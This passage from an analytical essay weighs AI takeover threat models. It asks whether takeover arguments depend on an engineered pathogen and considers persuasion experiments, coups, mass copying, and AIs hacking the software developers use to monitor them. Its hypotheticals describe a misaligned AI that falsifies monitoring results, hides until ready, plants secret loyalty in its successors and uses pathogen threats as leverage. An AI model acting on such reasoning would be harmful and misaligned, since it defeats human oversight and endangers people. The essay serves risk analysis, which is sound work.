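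How much an argument depends on its example also varies with its conclusion. A commenter argued that the story in which everybody dies with no warning and no sign of preparation needs nanotechnology, because without it an AI would have to build and maintain supply chains before it could do without people. That seems right. A slower takeover through politics, money or machines might be just as lasting, but people would have a chance to see it coming. Someone who drops the nanotechnology, or the pathogen, should therefore check whether the argument still supports the same conclusion or only a weaker one.

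### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts much of the argument about vastly superhuman AI but thinks Yudkowsky's stories mislead. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that if incredibly powerful AI systems with conflicting goals were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future. He also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup.

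Christiano objects that by the time an AI can easily overpower humanity with nanotechnology, weaker AIs will have either killed people "in more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that conceals its abilities while it waits. Christiano doubts that this could go on for long, because developers train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back. He expects people to see slightly less impressive achievements before anything as dramatic as molecular nanotechnology.

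Another researcher argued in a comment on the post that takeover stories should be about the first AI strong enough to make a serious attempt, and that the AI in Yudkowsky's stories is vastly smarter than it needs to be. If people have aligned AIs that are nearly as capable by then, the researcher added, the situation is much less frightening than the story suggests. This doesn't refute the four steps, but it makes them less relevant, because an argument that is sound about superintelligence may reveal little about the attempt that decides the outcome.

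Christiano also argues that hopes for safety, like fears of takeover, can rest on the claim that at least one of several routes would work. He says Yudkowsky is appropriately open-minded about what future AIs might think of, but much less so about what future researchers might think of. This does not make the two sides equal, since a vastly superhuman AI would by assumption be better at finding routes than people are. Christiano's point matters more while people are still ahead of AI, or nearly level with it, and have time to look for solutions.

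### Whether anything could refute the argument

When defenders of the takeover argument fall back on unnamed methods, critics often object that no evidence could count against their conclusion. One commenter on titotal's post asked what could count as evidence that a superintelligence cannot do something, other than the physical difficulty of doing it.

A commenter in that thread replied that physical arguments do count and that some are decisive. For example, nobody needs to worry that an AI will crash the Moon into the Earth. Good physical arguments against whole classes of weapon would similarly narrow the options an AI could search. The commenter conceded that weaker arguments rarely help, since nobody can know in advance which practically solvable problems a far superior mind would fail to solve. This reply answers part of the charge but leaves much of it unanswered, because nobody can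 check whether an undescribed method is physically possible.

The claim is also conditional. It concerns what would happen if a vastly superhuman AI had conflicting goals and was free to act, but people can test its assumptions before that happens. The chess prediction is persuasive because anyone can test it by playing. For this claim, people can observe whether AIs that reason much better than experts also speed up laboratory science, or whether the slow steps keep holding them back. They can also set up contests in which a stronger system starts with fewer resources, and measure how much of a handicap skill overcomes. If large gains in reasoning kept producing small gains in such settings, the claim that a cleverer AI would find some way to win should become much less convincing.

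Defenders have not always made their view easy to test. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky tends to assert that long-run considerations already apply in the short run, while making predictions that take effect only later, so his track record is impossible to assess. Christiano offers to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky thinks would help. Under the removal test, defenders already have to estimate how likely the unlisted routes are, and to answer Christiano they should also say what evidence would lower that estimate. Anyone who is sure that humanity would always find a defence should likewise say what evidence would make them less sure, since that belief is just as hard to refute by examining particular cases.

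In the discussion of Buterin's essay, the commenter Gavin Runeblade suspected that people often argue about an AI's exact method instead of arguing about whether it would be that much smarter than humans. The nanotechnology dispute fits this description fairly well, since titotal's analysis assumed no intelligence explosion, while the main objectors cared only about what a literal superintelligence could do.

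### If the capability assumption is granted

A vastly superhuman AI would probably take over if its goals conflicted with ours, it were free to act and had time to prepare, and no AI of similar ability opposed it. This conclusion does not depend on any single weapon, such as an engineered disease or a swarm of diamond-like machines. A critic who accepts the assumptions but disputes the conclusion needs a reason to think that, in the world as a whole, extra intelligence soon stops bringing extra power, much as extra skill soon stops helping in noughts and crosses but not in chess. The best reason available is that laboratory work is slow, but this applies much less to routes that rely on people, money and software.

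The conclusion is nearly as strong as the capability assumption, which provides most of its support. The unlisted routes are plausible only because the AI is so much better than us at finding them. An author who assumes the AI is only about as able as skilled people cannot appeal to methods nobody can foresee, and has to name at least one that would work.

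## Near-human AI: the argument that a pathogen may be essential

Some writers think that a near-human AI could realistically take over only by using an engineered pathogen. If they are right, an author who removes the pathogen from a takeover argument has to either give up the conclusion or assume a more capable AI.

### The argument from scarcity

According to this argument, a near-human AI may have no good way to overcome eight billion people without a pathogen. It cannot count on inventing a new kind of weapon, so it must choose among the kinds that exist. Most of those require soldiers, factories and large stocks of material, all of which people control. A disease that passes from person to person makes its own copies, so it requires comparatively little labour or industry. Designing it takes a great deal of knowledge, which an AI has.

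Carl Shulman, who devised the rule described earlier for when a rational AI would attack, gave a detailed version of this reasoning in a 2023 interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He argues that sudden growth in thinking power favours uses that don't depend on large existing stocks of things. A better program immediately makes every chip that runs it more useful, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips made from then on. An AI that seeks power while people still own the machines should therefore prefer methods that take much knowledge and little equipment. Shulman names cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he thinks biological weapons depend less than any other weapon of mass destruction on physical plant such as centrifuges and uranium mines.

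In Shulman's account, a pathogen would work much like a nuclear deterrent. Governments that found their AIs misbehaving could destroy the server farms, but they might hesitate if an AI had shown that it could kill most of their citizens. The AI could use the delay to build robots and infrastructure that would survive without people. Patel asked whether governments wouldn't rather lose most of their population than lose power for good. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and promises that might turn out to be true. He thinks the threat would hold off many countermeasures but would not by itself be enough for the AI to take over everything.

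Shulman's AI is also stronger than near-human AI. He imagines that AI has already sped up AI research enormously and that its skill in biology is at the extreme of human ability, which puts it at about the level of TED AI or beyond. His point about equipment also applies to a weaker system, which would start without factories too, but his point about biology applies less well because it relies on the AI being extraordinarily good at biology.

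### How much AI risk is biological risk?

An online discussion of this question began with a questioner adding up forecasts, from the prediction site Metaculus, of what might cause a global catastrophe. The total was 132%, which suggested that some catastrophes fell under two headings, and the questioner guessed that almost half of AI risk might also be biological risk. This is weak evidence, as the questioner recognised, because the number of forecasters varied a lot between questions and their answers need not add up.

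Participants' estimates of the overlap ranged from almost none to almost total. One put it at nearly 100% for the near and medium term, because biotechnology seemed the only way for an AI to drive humanity extinct with a decent chance of success. This participant said an AI would be foolish to pursue nanotechnology when biological weapons already existed. They also rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, so their estimate concerned AI that stays fairly close to human ability.

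When someone raised nuclear weapons, the participant answered that only a few countries have enough of them and that people have to launch them. Military procedures exist to stop one deceived officer from launching them, and an AI that seized a warhead in its bunker could only blow up the bunker. The participant thought the most likely nuclear route was a false alarm, in which an AI convinces a government that enemy missiles are on their way.

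A biosecurity researcher disagreed, arguing that biology is hard and that AI tools that speed up work on dangerous diseases also speed up work on defences. The objection was not that a near-human AI had better routes to takeover. It is not obvious that a designed disease could kill everyone while people were trying to stop it, and even less obvious that an AI of human ability could find one. The researcher thought that once AIs were fast or numerous enough to outmatch humanity collectively, people would be vulnerable in so many ways that closing one route would hardly matter.

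This reply is a problem for the scarcity argument, which depends on the alternatives being poor and the disease working. If the alternatives are poor and the disease would fail too, a near-human AI has no good route to takeover and would probably lose.

The figure of nearly 100% was also about extinction, not takeover. Persuasion, bargaining and coups are poor ways to make humanity extinct, but they could still be among the best ways to take control.

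### Winning the trust of a company or government

One critic of the view that disease comes first thinks an AI would find politics easier. To use a disease, an AI must run somewhere without supervision, have time to get the weapon made, and keep a group of loyal followers alive through the collapse that follows. It must also prevent any government from working out what happened and striking back. To win politically, it mainly has to convince its company or its government to trust it more than they trust future models, and so give it authority over them. The critic suggests that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4o had already won a weak form of this loyalty without really trying.

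The comparison is a little unfair because it lists every step of one plan but only the first step of the other, which is gaining a company's trust. The company could later withdraw that trust, so the AI would still have to turn it into control that people could not take back, and extend that control to rival companies and other governments.

Shulman suggested that an AI that had taken control of its own servers could offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, in return for infrastructure and labour. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman replied that each would worry that another would accept first, and he compared the AI to the Spanish conquerors of Mexico. They were far too few to win by force, but their advantage in weapons attracted allies. Most of the people who overthrew the Aztec empire were locals, and the Spanish gradually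 subjugated them as well.

The conquerors, however, brought better weapons, while a near-human AI might have little to offer that its customers could not get elsewhere. Shulman's AI combines its offers with threats, including biological ones, so without a pathogen it could still bargain, but from a weaker position.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

Politics depends on persuasion, and AI systems are already persuasive in some settings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

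In the first three experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

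The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers in most groups. One group had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten positions themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved opinion further than any human group did, and about 13 points further than the control conversation did.

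| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human speed and cut its replies from an average of 294 words to about 55. It then did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation when slowed, compared with about 37 at full speed, and the number of claims predicted how much people's opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate.

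The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from writing faster, not from understanding people better. A near-human AI could have that advantage without being cleverer than anyone. The AI also affected behaviour in a fourth experiment, in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

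When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

The experiments did not measure political control. The participants had agreed to talk, had little at stake and heard only one side. An AI seeking power would have to persuade officials who have a lot to lose, take advice from its rivals and can reverse their decisions. The researchers acknowledge that politicians or negotiators might have done better than the people they tested, and that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade. They also leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters because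 an AI that worked with an official every day would have hundreds of them.

The results make the political route somewhat more plausible for near-human AI, but are far from showing that it would work. Shulman was cautious about persuasion even for a stronger AI, telling Patel that people resist it a good deal and that it is one tool among several.

### Strength in numbers

The several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's essay for Cold Takes are a different reason to doubt that a near-human AI needs a disease. That figure comes from two estimates. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power that trained the system could then run copies for

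10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

in total. That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million.

Amodei says his lower figure, in the millions, matches the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027. But at 10 to 100 times human speed, three million copies would do as many hours of thinking as 30 to 300 million people, so the two pictures are more similar than they seem.

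A large population of AIs would still need a way to turn its labour into control, and people could switch off the servers it runs on. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would first need an "AI headquarters", property where they could operate servers and factories without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might hide on a company's own servers while appearing to do their normal work. The headquarters could then gather allies and weapons until people were reluctant to attack it, as they are with many small countries today. To complete the takeover, he suggests the AIs could acquire overwhelming amounts of military equipment, control of most of the world's computers, or extremely powerful weapons, such as biological ones.

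Disease is only one of several ways a takeover could succeed in Karnofsky's account, but the others are also hard to achieve. Building an army takes factories and time. Infiltrating most of the world's computers means defeating defenders who have AIs of their own, unless those AIs have joined the attack. Karnofsky assumes they have, because his essay starts from the premise that AI systems coordinate against humanity. He leaves the reasons for that coordination to another time. If AIs at different companies had different goals, or if most AIs were loyal, many copies would be working for the defence.

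The scarcity argument first assumes that a near-human AI must use means that roughly exist today. That assumption would be doubtful if the copies coordinated, because hundreds of millions of skilled researchers working together could probably invent new means. They would need time and laboratories, so the argument still has some force for an AI that must act within months.

### Coups and robots

A coup needs far fewer people than a war. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is about people who use AI to seize power, but an AI acting for itself could use similar methods. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only them. The head of an AI company could order its AIs to give the next generation a secret loyalty, which each generation would pass on until AIs with that loyalty controlled military robots. Or a few people could keep the most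 capable AI to themselves and use it for weapons research, hacking and political strategy. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Secret loyalty is the method that matters most for a misaligned AI, because the AI could be loyal to itself. It might not need to plan the coup. Forethought notes that people might seize power with the help of AIs that only pretended to serve them, then lose it to those AIs. A coup in one country is not a takeover of the world, but if rapid AI progress made that country dominant, whoever controlled it might effectively control the rest.

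These methods do not obviously suit a near-human AI. Forethought assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and that can operate robots able to replace soldiers. People of ordinary ability have staged many coups, so the main obstacle is probably access to armed force. Until governments give AI control of weapons, an AI would have to rely on human soldiers, who may refuse.

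Robots are an unpromising choice for an early takeover attempt because somebody has to build them first. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but adds that robots able to match people at every task need significant technical progress. Shulman expects rival powers to build robot industries and armies quickly once they can, because each will fear falling behind. If AIs secretly controlled those machines, they could take over by having the automated army ignore its orders. They would not need a pathogen, but they would have had to wait for people to build the army.

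### Why cyberattack comes first

Shulman puts more emphasis on hacking than on disease. Developers train, monitor and restrict AI systems with software, and that software runs on computers the AI might be able to break into. An AI that controlled those computers could falsify the results and keep receiving hardware from people who thought nothing was wrong. Without a failure of this kind, its developers would notice hostile behaviour and train it away.

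Hacking alone is not enough for a takeover. An AI could steal money to hire people, but Shulman says it could not build a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars. In the terms of Barrett and Baum's fault tree, breaking the developers' controls sits beneath an AND gate because most plans need it, while an engineered disease sits beneath an OR gate because bargaining, allies or robots could take its place. If Shulman is right, protecting the computers that developers use to supervise AI would do more to prevent a takeover than proof that engineered diseases cannot work.

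The forum post *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* contrasts pathogens, which can attack only human bodies, with AI, which can attack computers, infrastructure, and social and economic systems. This range of targets is a good reason to expect an AI to have many ways of doing harm, but a weaker reason to expect it to have many ways of taking over, especially if it needs the same power grids and supply chains that humans rely on.

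### Why not wait?

Most of these alternatives will be far better in a few years for an AI that stays hidden while people build robots, automate their armies and come to rely on its advice. Shulman brings in disease for the case where the AI attempts a takeover relatively early, and an AI that could safely wait would not need a pathogen.

People may discover the plan while the AI waits, which is a danger in addition to the rival AIs that worry Sotala. Shulman stresses that such a secret would be hard to keep, because training constantly pushes AIs towards whatever people rate highly, and people would rate evidence of a conspiracy very highly. He thinks no human conspiracy has ever faced that much pressure to expose itself.

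An AI's own successors may also threaten it. Suppose a company's current model has picked up goals its developers did not intend. The company is already training a more capable model by the same unreliable methods, and the new model may well end up with different goals again. If the old model does nothing, the new one may eventually take over, and the old model could get as little of what it wants as if people had stayed in charge. The old model cannot avoid this successor problem simply by improving itself, because the improved version may also have different goals and would then resist any attempt to change it back.

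An AI that faces replacement has limited time to act and only the options open to a near-human system. Under Shulman's rule, the prospect of replacement has the same effect as a rival, so even a poor chance of success may be worth taking. The scarcity argument is most persuasive for an AI in this position.

However, AIs may find it easier than people do to align a successor. Instead of starting from scratch, a model might be able to keep learning or train a copy of itself with one setting changed. It might also put more effort into the task. If a company's model became misaligned because the company put too little effort into safety, the model could put more into aligning its successor and succeed where the company failed. This work would not look suspicious, since AI companies intend to have their AIs build the next generation.

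The AI would have to do this under supervision. If its supervisors understood its method, they might use it to give AIs the goals they wanted, and if they realised what the AI was doing, they could shut it down. Careful supervision should therefore make the successor problem harder for the AI, at least while people can still follow the work. The AI and its successor might also agree to a bargain that gives each part of what it wants, which would remove much of the AI's reason to attack early.

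Some AIs might ignore the problem of aligning their successors, much as many developers do. A model could reason that if it refused to help build its successor, another company's AI would go ahead anyway. Companies also prefer models that get on with their research, which may favour those that believe their alignment techniques are good enough. Such an AI would neither attack early nor secure its successor's goals.

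Even an AI that understood the problem might not use a pathogen. If it could evade supervision for long enough to organise a biological attack, it could probably plant a hidden loyalty in the next model instead, as in Forethought's coup scenarios. That would require no laboratory or human accomplices, and it might never be discovered. A pathogen would be the better choice only if the AI could act freely in the outside world but could not interfere with its company's training of new models. This could happen if the AI had escaped from the company, for instance, but an AI would want to act early in other cases too.

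### Essential, most likely or neither

The claim that a near-human AI needs a pathogen is too strong. It holds only if the AI cannot wait, cannot influence its successors, and has no access to weapons or to the people who control them. The claim is more plausible for extinction than for takeover, because the main alternatives to a pathogen depend on living people.

Disease may still be the likeliest single route for a near-human AI that has to act soon, even if it is not essential. This is uncertain because nobody has tested whether an AI could turn trust into lasting control, and the biosecurity researcher may be right that a near-human system could not find a suitable disease. The likeliest route may also account for less than half the risk. One forecaster who finds disease the most compelling early route gives it only about a third of the probability.

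For near-human AI, the takeover argument depends partly on a pathogen. Without one, the chance of an early takeover would probably be noticeably lower, though not close to zero. Arguing that such an AI would probably succeed is harder, because none of the other routes looks probable at this level of capability. That argument requires both that the disease works and that the AI can run the world afterwards.

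## What a takeover by pathogen would require beyond the pathogen

A near-human AI whose only route to takeover is a pathogen would need more than a suitable disease. It would also have to get physical work done, keep the plan secret, kill a far larger share of humanity than any past pandemic has, overcome the survivors, and keep running without its human workforce. In the terms of Barrett and Baum's fault tree, these conditions sit beneath an AND gate, so the takeover fails if any one of them is not met.

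### RAND's study of extinction

A team at RAND, a US research organisation, drew up a similar list of conditions in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

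"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a 2025 RAND report, examines nuclear war, climate change and pathogens. If an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, the catastrophe would be enormous, but people are too numerous and too widely spread for it to kill everyone. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either. Much more potent greenhouse gases, made in industrial quantities, could in principle leave the Earth uninhabitable, although the RAND team was unsure what AI would contribute to this.

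The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these means:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The RAND team could not determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that "we cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer sounds more confident in his article, writing that designers could probably achieve nearly 100% lethality and that the main difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

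One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis RAND tested, but failing to find one proves little, since a cleverer planner might have found it. The result is therefore stronger evidence about a near-human AI, which must work with means that people already understand, than about a vastly superhuman one. Extinction is also a stricter standard than takeover, because an AI that wants control needs only the last three items on the list.

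### Hands in the laboratory

An AI on a server needs people or robots to do physical laboratory work, and RAND's team doubted that it could manage without either human help or robots able to do many kinds of work. Good instructions may not be enough, because laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

The best public evidence on how far AI instructions make up for missing skill is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without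 the safety classifiers that companies normally attach to them. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly, and tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

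Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial bears only indirectly on takeover, because it tested mid-2025 models helping people, not an AI acting for itself. As the researcher David Manheim puts it in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, "AI bio is not one thing". An AI pursuing its own plan would have reason to hire experienced staff instead of novices, and could supervise them throughout instead of waiting for questions. The models of late 2026 are also stronger. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and no need for secrecy, while an AI working in secret would have to arrange such a laboratory without being discovered.

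### Secrecy

Anyone who helps might expose the plan. If each helper independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the probability that n helpers all keep the secret is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 61% for 50 helpers and less than 1% for 500. An AI could reduce this risk by telling its helpers very little, as in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story, where the person who does the work doesn't know that an AI is involved. But helpers who know little cannot correct mistakes they do not recognise, and the AI cannot count on their loyalty later.

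The AI has to hide itself as well as its work on the pathogen. Its developers can watch it while it stays inside their company. If it escapes, it must find money and computing power while people try to shut it down, and it falls behind the companies' newer models unless it can improve itself with far fewer resources than they have. Some AI safety researchers therefore think an AI of roughly human ability would do better to subvert the institutions it already works for than to escape.

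### How deadly the disease would have to be

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that people who worry about existential risk exaggerate the danger from disease. He examines the case made by Toby Ord, another philosopher, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered disease at about 3% over the following century. Ord notes that some past pandemics killed 25 to 50% of the people in whole regions. Thorstad instead takes this history as evidence that societies were resilient, because even the worst of these pandemics did not end civilisation in the places they struck.

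Thorstad also says that experts widely regard existential risk from biology in this century as quite low. One reader objected that he supported this with only two groups of researchers and a panel that a member of one group had convened. That is thin evidence for a claim about experts in general, but Ord's 3% estimate is not well supported either. Another reader, who was inclined to worry about biological risk, found the estimate ad hoc and opaque.

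The strongest reply is that history contains no capable attempt to kill everybody with a pathogen. Natural diseases evolve under pressures that do not reward killing everybody, and few people who wanted to kill everybody have ever had the means. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* compares our position to that of people in 1900, who faced no risk of nuclear winter because nobody yet knew how to build the bombs, but who would have been wrong to infer that the risk would always be zero. People in this debate often cite mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules. People, animals and plants might have little natural defence against such organisms. Sceptics answer that mirror life may be too hard to create and that defenders might find ways to counter it.

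The reply weakens Thorstad's inference from past pandemics, but it concerns what somebody will eventually know. An AI that must act early because it faces replacement can use only what it knows or can work out in time. Thorstad's scepticism is therefore more persuasive about a near-human AI that must act early than about engineered disease over a whole century.

Lethality is also only half of the calculation, because a disease kills only the people it reaches. If it reaches a share a of the population and kills a share f of those, the number of survivors is

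N × (1 − a × f)

where N is the world's population. Vermeer points out in Scientific American that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. That figure assumes that the disease reaches everyone. If it killed 99.99% of those infected but reached only 95% of humanity, about 400 million people would survive. Once a disease is very deadly, isolation matters far more than any further increase in lethality, and people who hear of a disease that deadly have every reason to isolate themselves.

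### Defeating the survivors

An AI that seeks control has less reason to hunt down every remote village than one that seeks extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, mainly argues that an AI that has won control can take as long as it likes over what it does next. On this view, RAND examined the wrong stage, and the first question should be how an AI would gain control.

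Participants in one online discussion disagreed about how many deaths a takeover by disease would require. An AI safety researcher suggested that killing 90% of people or fewer might be enough, depending on the AI's other advantages. But killing 90% would leave about 800 million people with modern weapons and a good idea of who their enemy was.

The researcher also considered a more extreme case, in which an AI controls 0.1% of the world's resources and kills 99.95% of its opponents. If the survivors' resources shrink in proportion to their numbers, they are left with about 0.05% of the original total. The AI then has twice as much as they do and could outgrow them.

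Both assumptions behind the result are doubtful for a near-human AI. Survivors would inherit the tools, stores and vehicles of the dead, so their resources would shrink much less than their numbers. The AI's own 0.1% would lose much of its value if it consisted of computers that depended on people to run them. According to The Sociable, RAND's team expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

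### What an AI needs to keep running

Self-sufficiency would free an AI from this difficulty. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines AIs as self-sufficient if they and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, they would have to maintain the power supply, buildings and computers. To grow, they would eventually have to mine raw materials, make chips, and build new data centres and power stations, all with robots. Over a longer period they would have to cope with pollution from their own industry, material shortages, and rare dangers such as solar storms that damage electrical equipment.

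Capability alone would not make an AI self-sufficient. An AI might be capable enough to run a power station through robots while people still did that work by hand. If everyone then died, it would have no way to keep the station running. Cotra expects companies to automate these jobs soon after AIs can do them, because automation would be cheaper and faster. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

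In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will stop needing humans. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance that this happens within 20 years below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Six years earlier, he had visited a company whose small delivery robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still have not. Working machines take years to become cheap, reliable and easy to repair, and he doubts that today's humanoid robots can match human hands.

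Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing machines useful quite suddenly. She also allows that superintelligent systems might develop tiny self-copying machines instead of relying on humanoid robots, but that route again assumes vastly superhuman AI.

Much of the disagreement concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because it would have lost thousands of workers who know how particular machines malfunction. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AIs to do those workers' jobs, because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs might learn a new task quickly by trial and error. Her first answer depends on people having chosen to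 automate the work before the takeover, and her second assumes an AI that learns in the physical world much better than today's systems do.

An AI might not need to be fully self-sufficient on the first day of a takeover. If a tenth of its chips failed every year and it could replace none of them, half would still work after six and a half years. That might be long enough to build factories, provided that the AI had electricity, cooling and a way to do physical work, which would be the first things to fail. Robots already bought for other purposes might do that work, and RAND researchers warned in a separate paper on robotics that millions of them might be only a software update away from serving a hostile AI. The AI would need enough robots in the right places, able to repair one another, and it would have to seize them at the right moment.

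### Loyal survivors

Some people who take the pathogen route seriously propose that the AI could get round this problem by keeping some people alive to work for it. These might be followers who believe in its cause, people it has paid, or people it coerces. They would maintain its computers through the collapse and then help rebuild the economy with the AI in charge.

The proposal depends on how many people the AI would need. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI population running takes tens of millions of people. She thinks the number will fall as automation spreads, and that once it reaches thousands or hundreds, relying on a small group of defectors or captives becomes a serious possibility. They would not need special expertise if the AI could direct them through cameras and earpieces.

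Lee agrees that an AI might run a society this way at least a decade before robots can fully replace people, but he thinks it would need tens of millions of workers. Mines, cables and forests are spread around the world, and even if machines did 99% of the work at each site, someone would have to be there to do the rest.

Lee's objection is strongest against an AI that wants to keep an industrial civilisation going. A smaller group of people could perhaps maintain one data centre with its own power supply for some years while the AI built up its robots. They would have to survive the collapse, escape retaliation, and keep obeying the AI after seeing what it had done. The AI would also need to recruit them in advance, which would make secrecy harder.

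### Need and ability

A less capable AI has fewer other routes to takeover and a worse chance of completing the pathogen route. The example below uses invented numbers to show how these two effects combine. It assumes that the five conditions at the start of this section are independent and equally likely to hold, and that the AI can also try every other route.

| | Early near-human AI | Stronger AI in a more automated world | Vastly superhuman AI |
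|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting each condition | 50% | 80% | 98% |
| Chance that the pathogen route succeeds | 3% | 33% | 90% |
| Chance that some other route succeeds | 2% | 20% | 99% |
| Total risk with the pathogen | 5% | 46% | 99.9% |
| Total risk without it | 2% | 20% | 99% |
| Reduction in risk, in percentage points | 3 | 26 | 0.9 |

As in the earlier table, the near-human AI depends heavily on the pathogen and the vastly superhuman one hardly needs it. But removing the pathogen lowers the risk most for the AI in between, because it is capable enough to meet the conditions for a takeover by pathogen but its other ways of taking over are still unreliable.

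The conditions are unlikely to be independent. An AI that can hide a laboratory can probably also hide its followers, and robots that could do the laboratory work might later maintain the power supply. If the conditions tend to hold together, the early AI's chance could be well above 3%. If one shared cause decided all five, it would be 50%. Critics who multiply the probabilities of many requirements as if they were independent can therefore make the route look less likely to succeed than it is.

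Whether the middle column ever describes the real world depends on the order in which different kinds of work are automated. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AIs to be able to do AI research without people before they can produce their own chips and power without people. That research would produce much more capable systems, and running the physical economy would then mainly require installing them widely and building enough robots. By the time the economy would run better without any people in it, she expects every country to depend on a fully automated military, so AIs could take over trivially if they wanted to and would not need a pathogen.

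If events happen in that order, an AI that needs a pathogen will probably exist before there are enough robots to keep it running after it uses one. The pathogen route looks much more dangerous if AI progress stalls somewhat above human level while robots keep spreading, because an AI with few ways to win by cleverness would then have machines to keep it running. If Lee's forecast is right, that combination is less likely, at least for the next two decades.

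None of these conditions protects people from an AI that misjudges its chances or does not care whether it outlasts its victims. Such an AI could release a disease, shut down within weeks as the power failed, and leave the survivors in control of a ruined world.

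## The test applied to published takeover scenarios

Three detailed takeover stories published in 2025 include an engineered disease. In each, an AI company trains a system with goals that its developers did not intend, and the system ends up in control of the world. Four questions help to establish how much each story depends on the disease:

- How capable is the AI when it uses the disease?
- What does it already control?
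- Does it use the disease to gain control, to make threats, to remove opponents, or to kill people after it has won?
- What would remain of the story, and of its authors' general argument, without the disease?

The authors have all commented on how seriously to take their plots. Their comments are good evidence of what they meant, but they do not settle the last question, because an author can sincerely believe a step is replaceable without having a replacement that works.

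### *AI 2027*: a disease after the takeover

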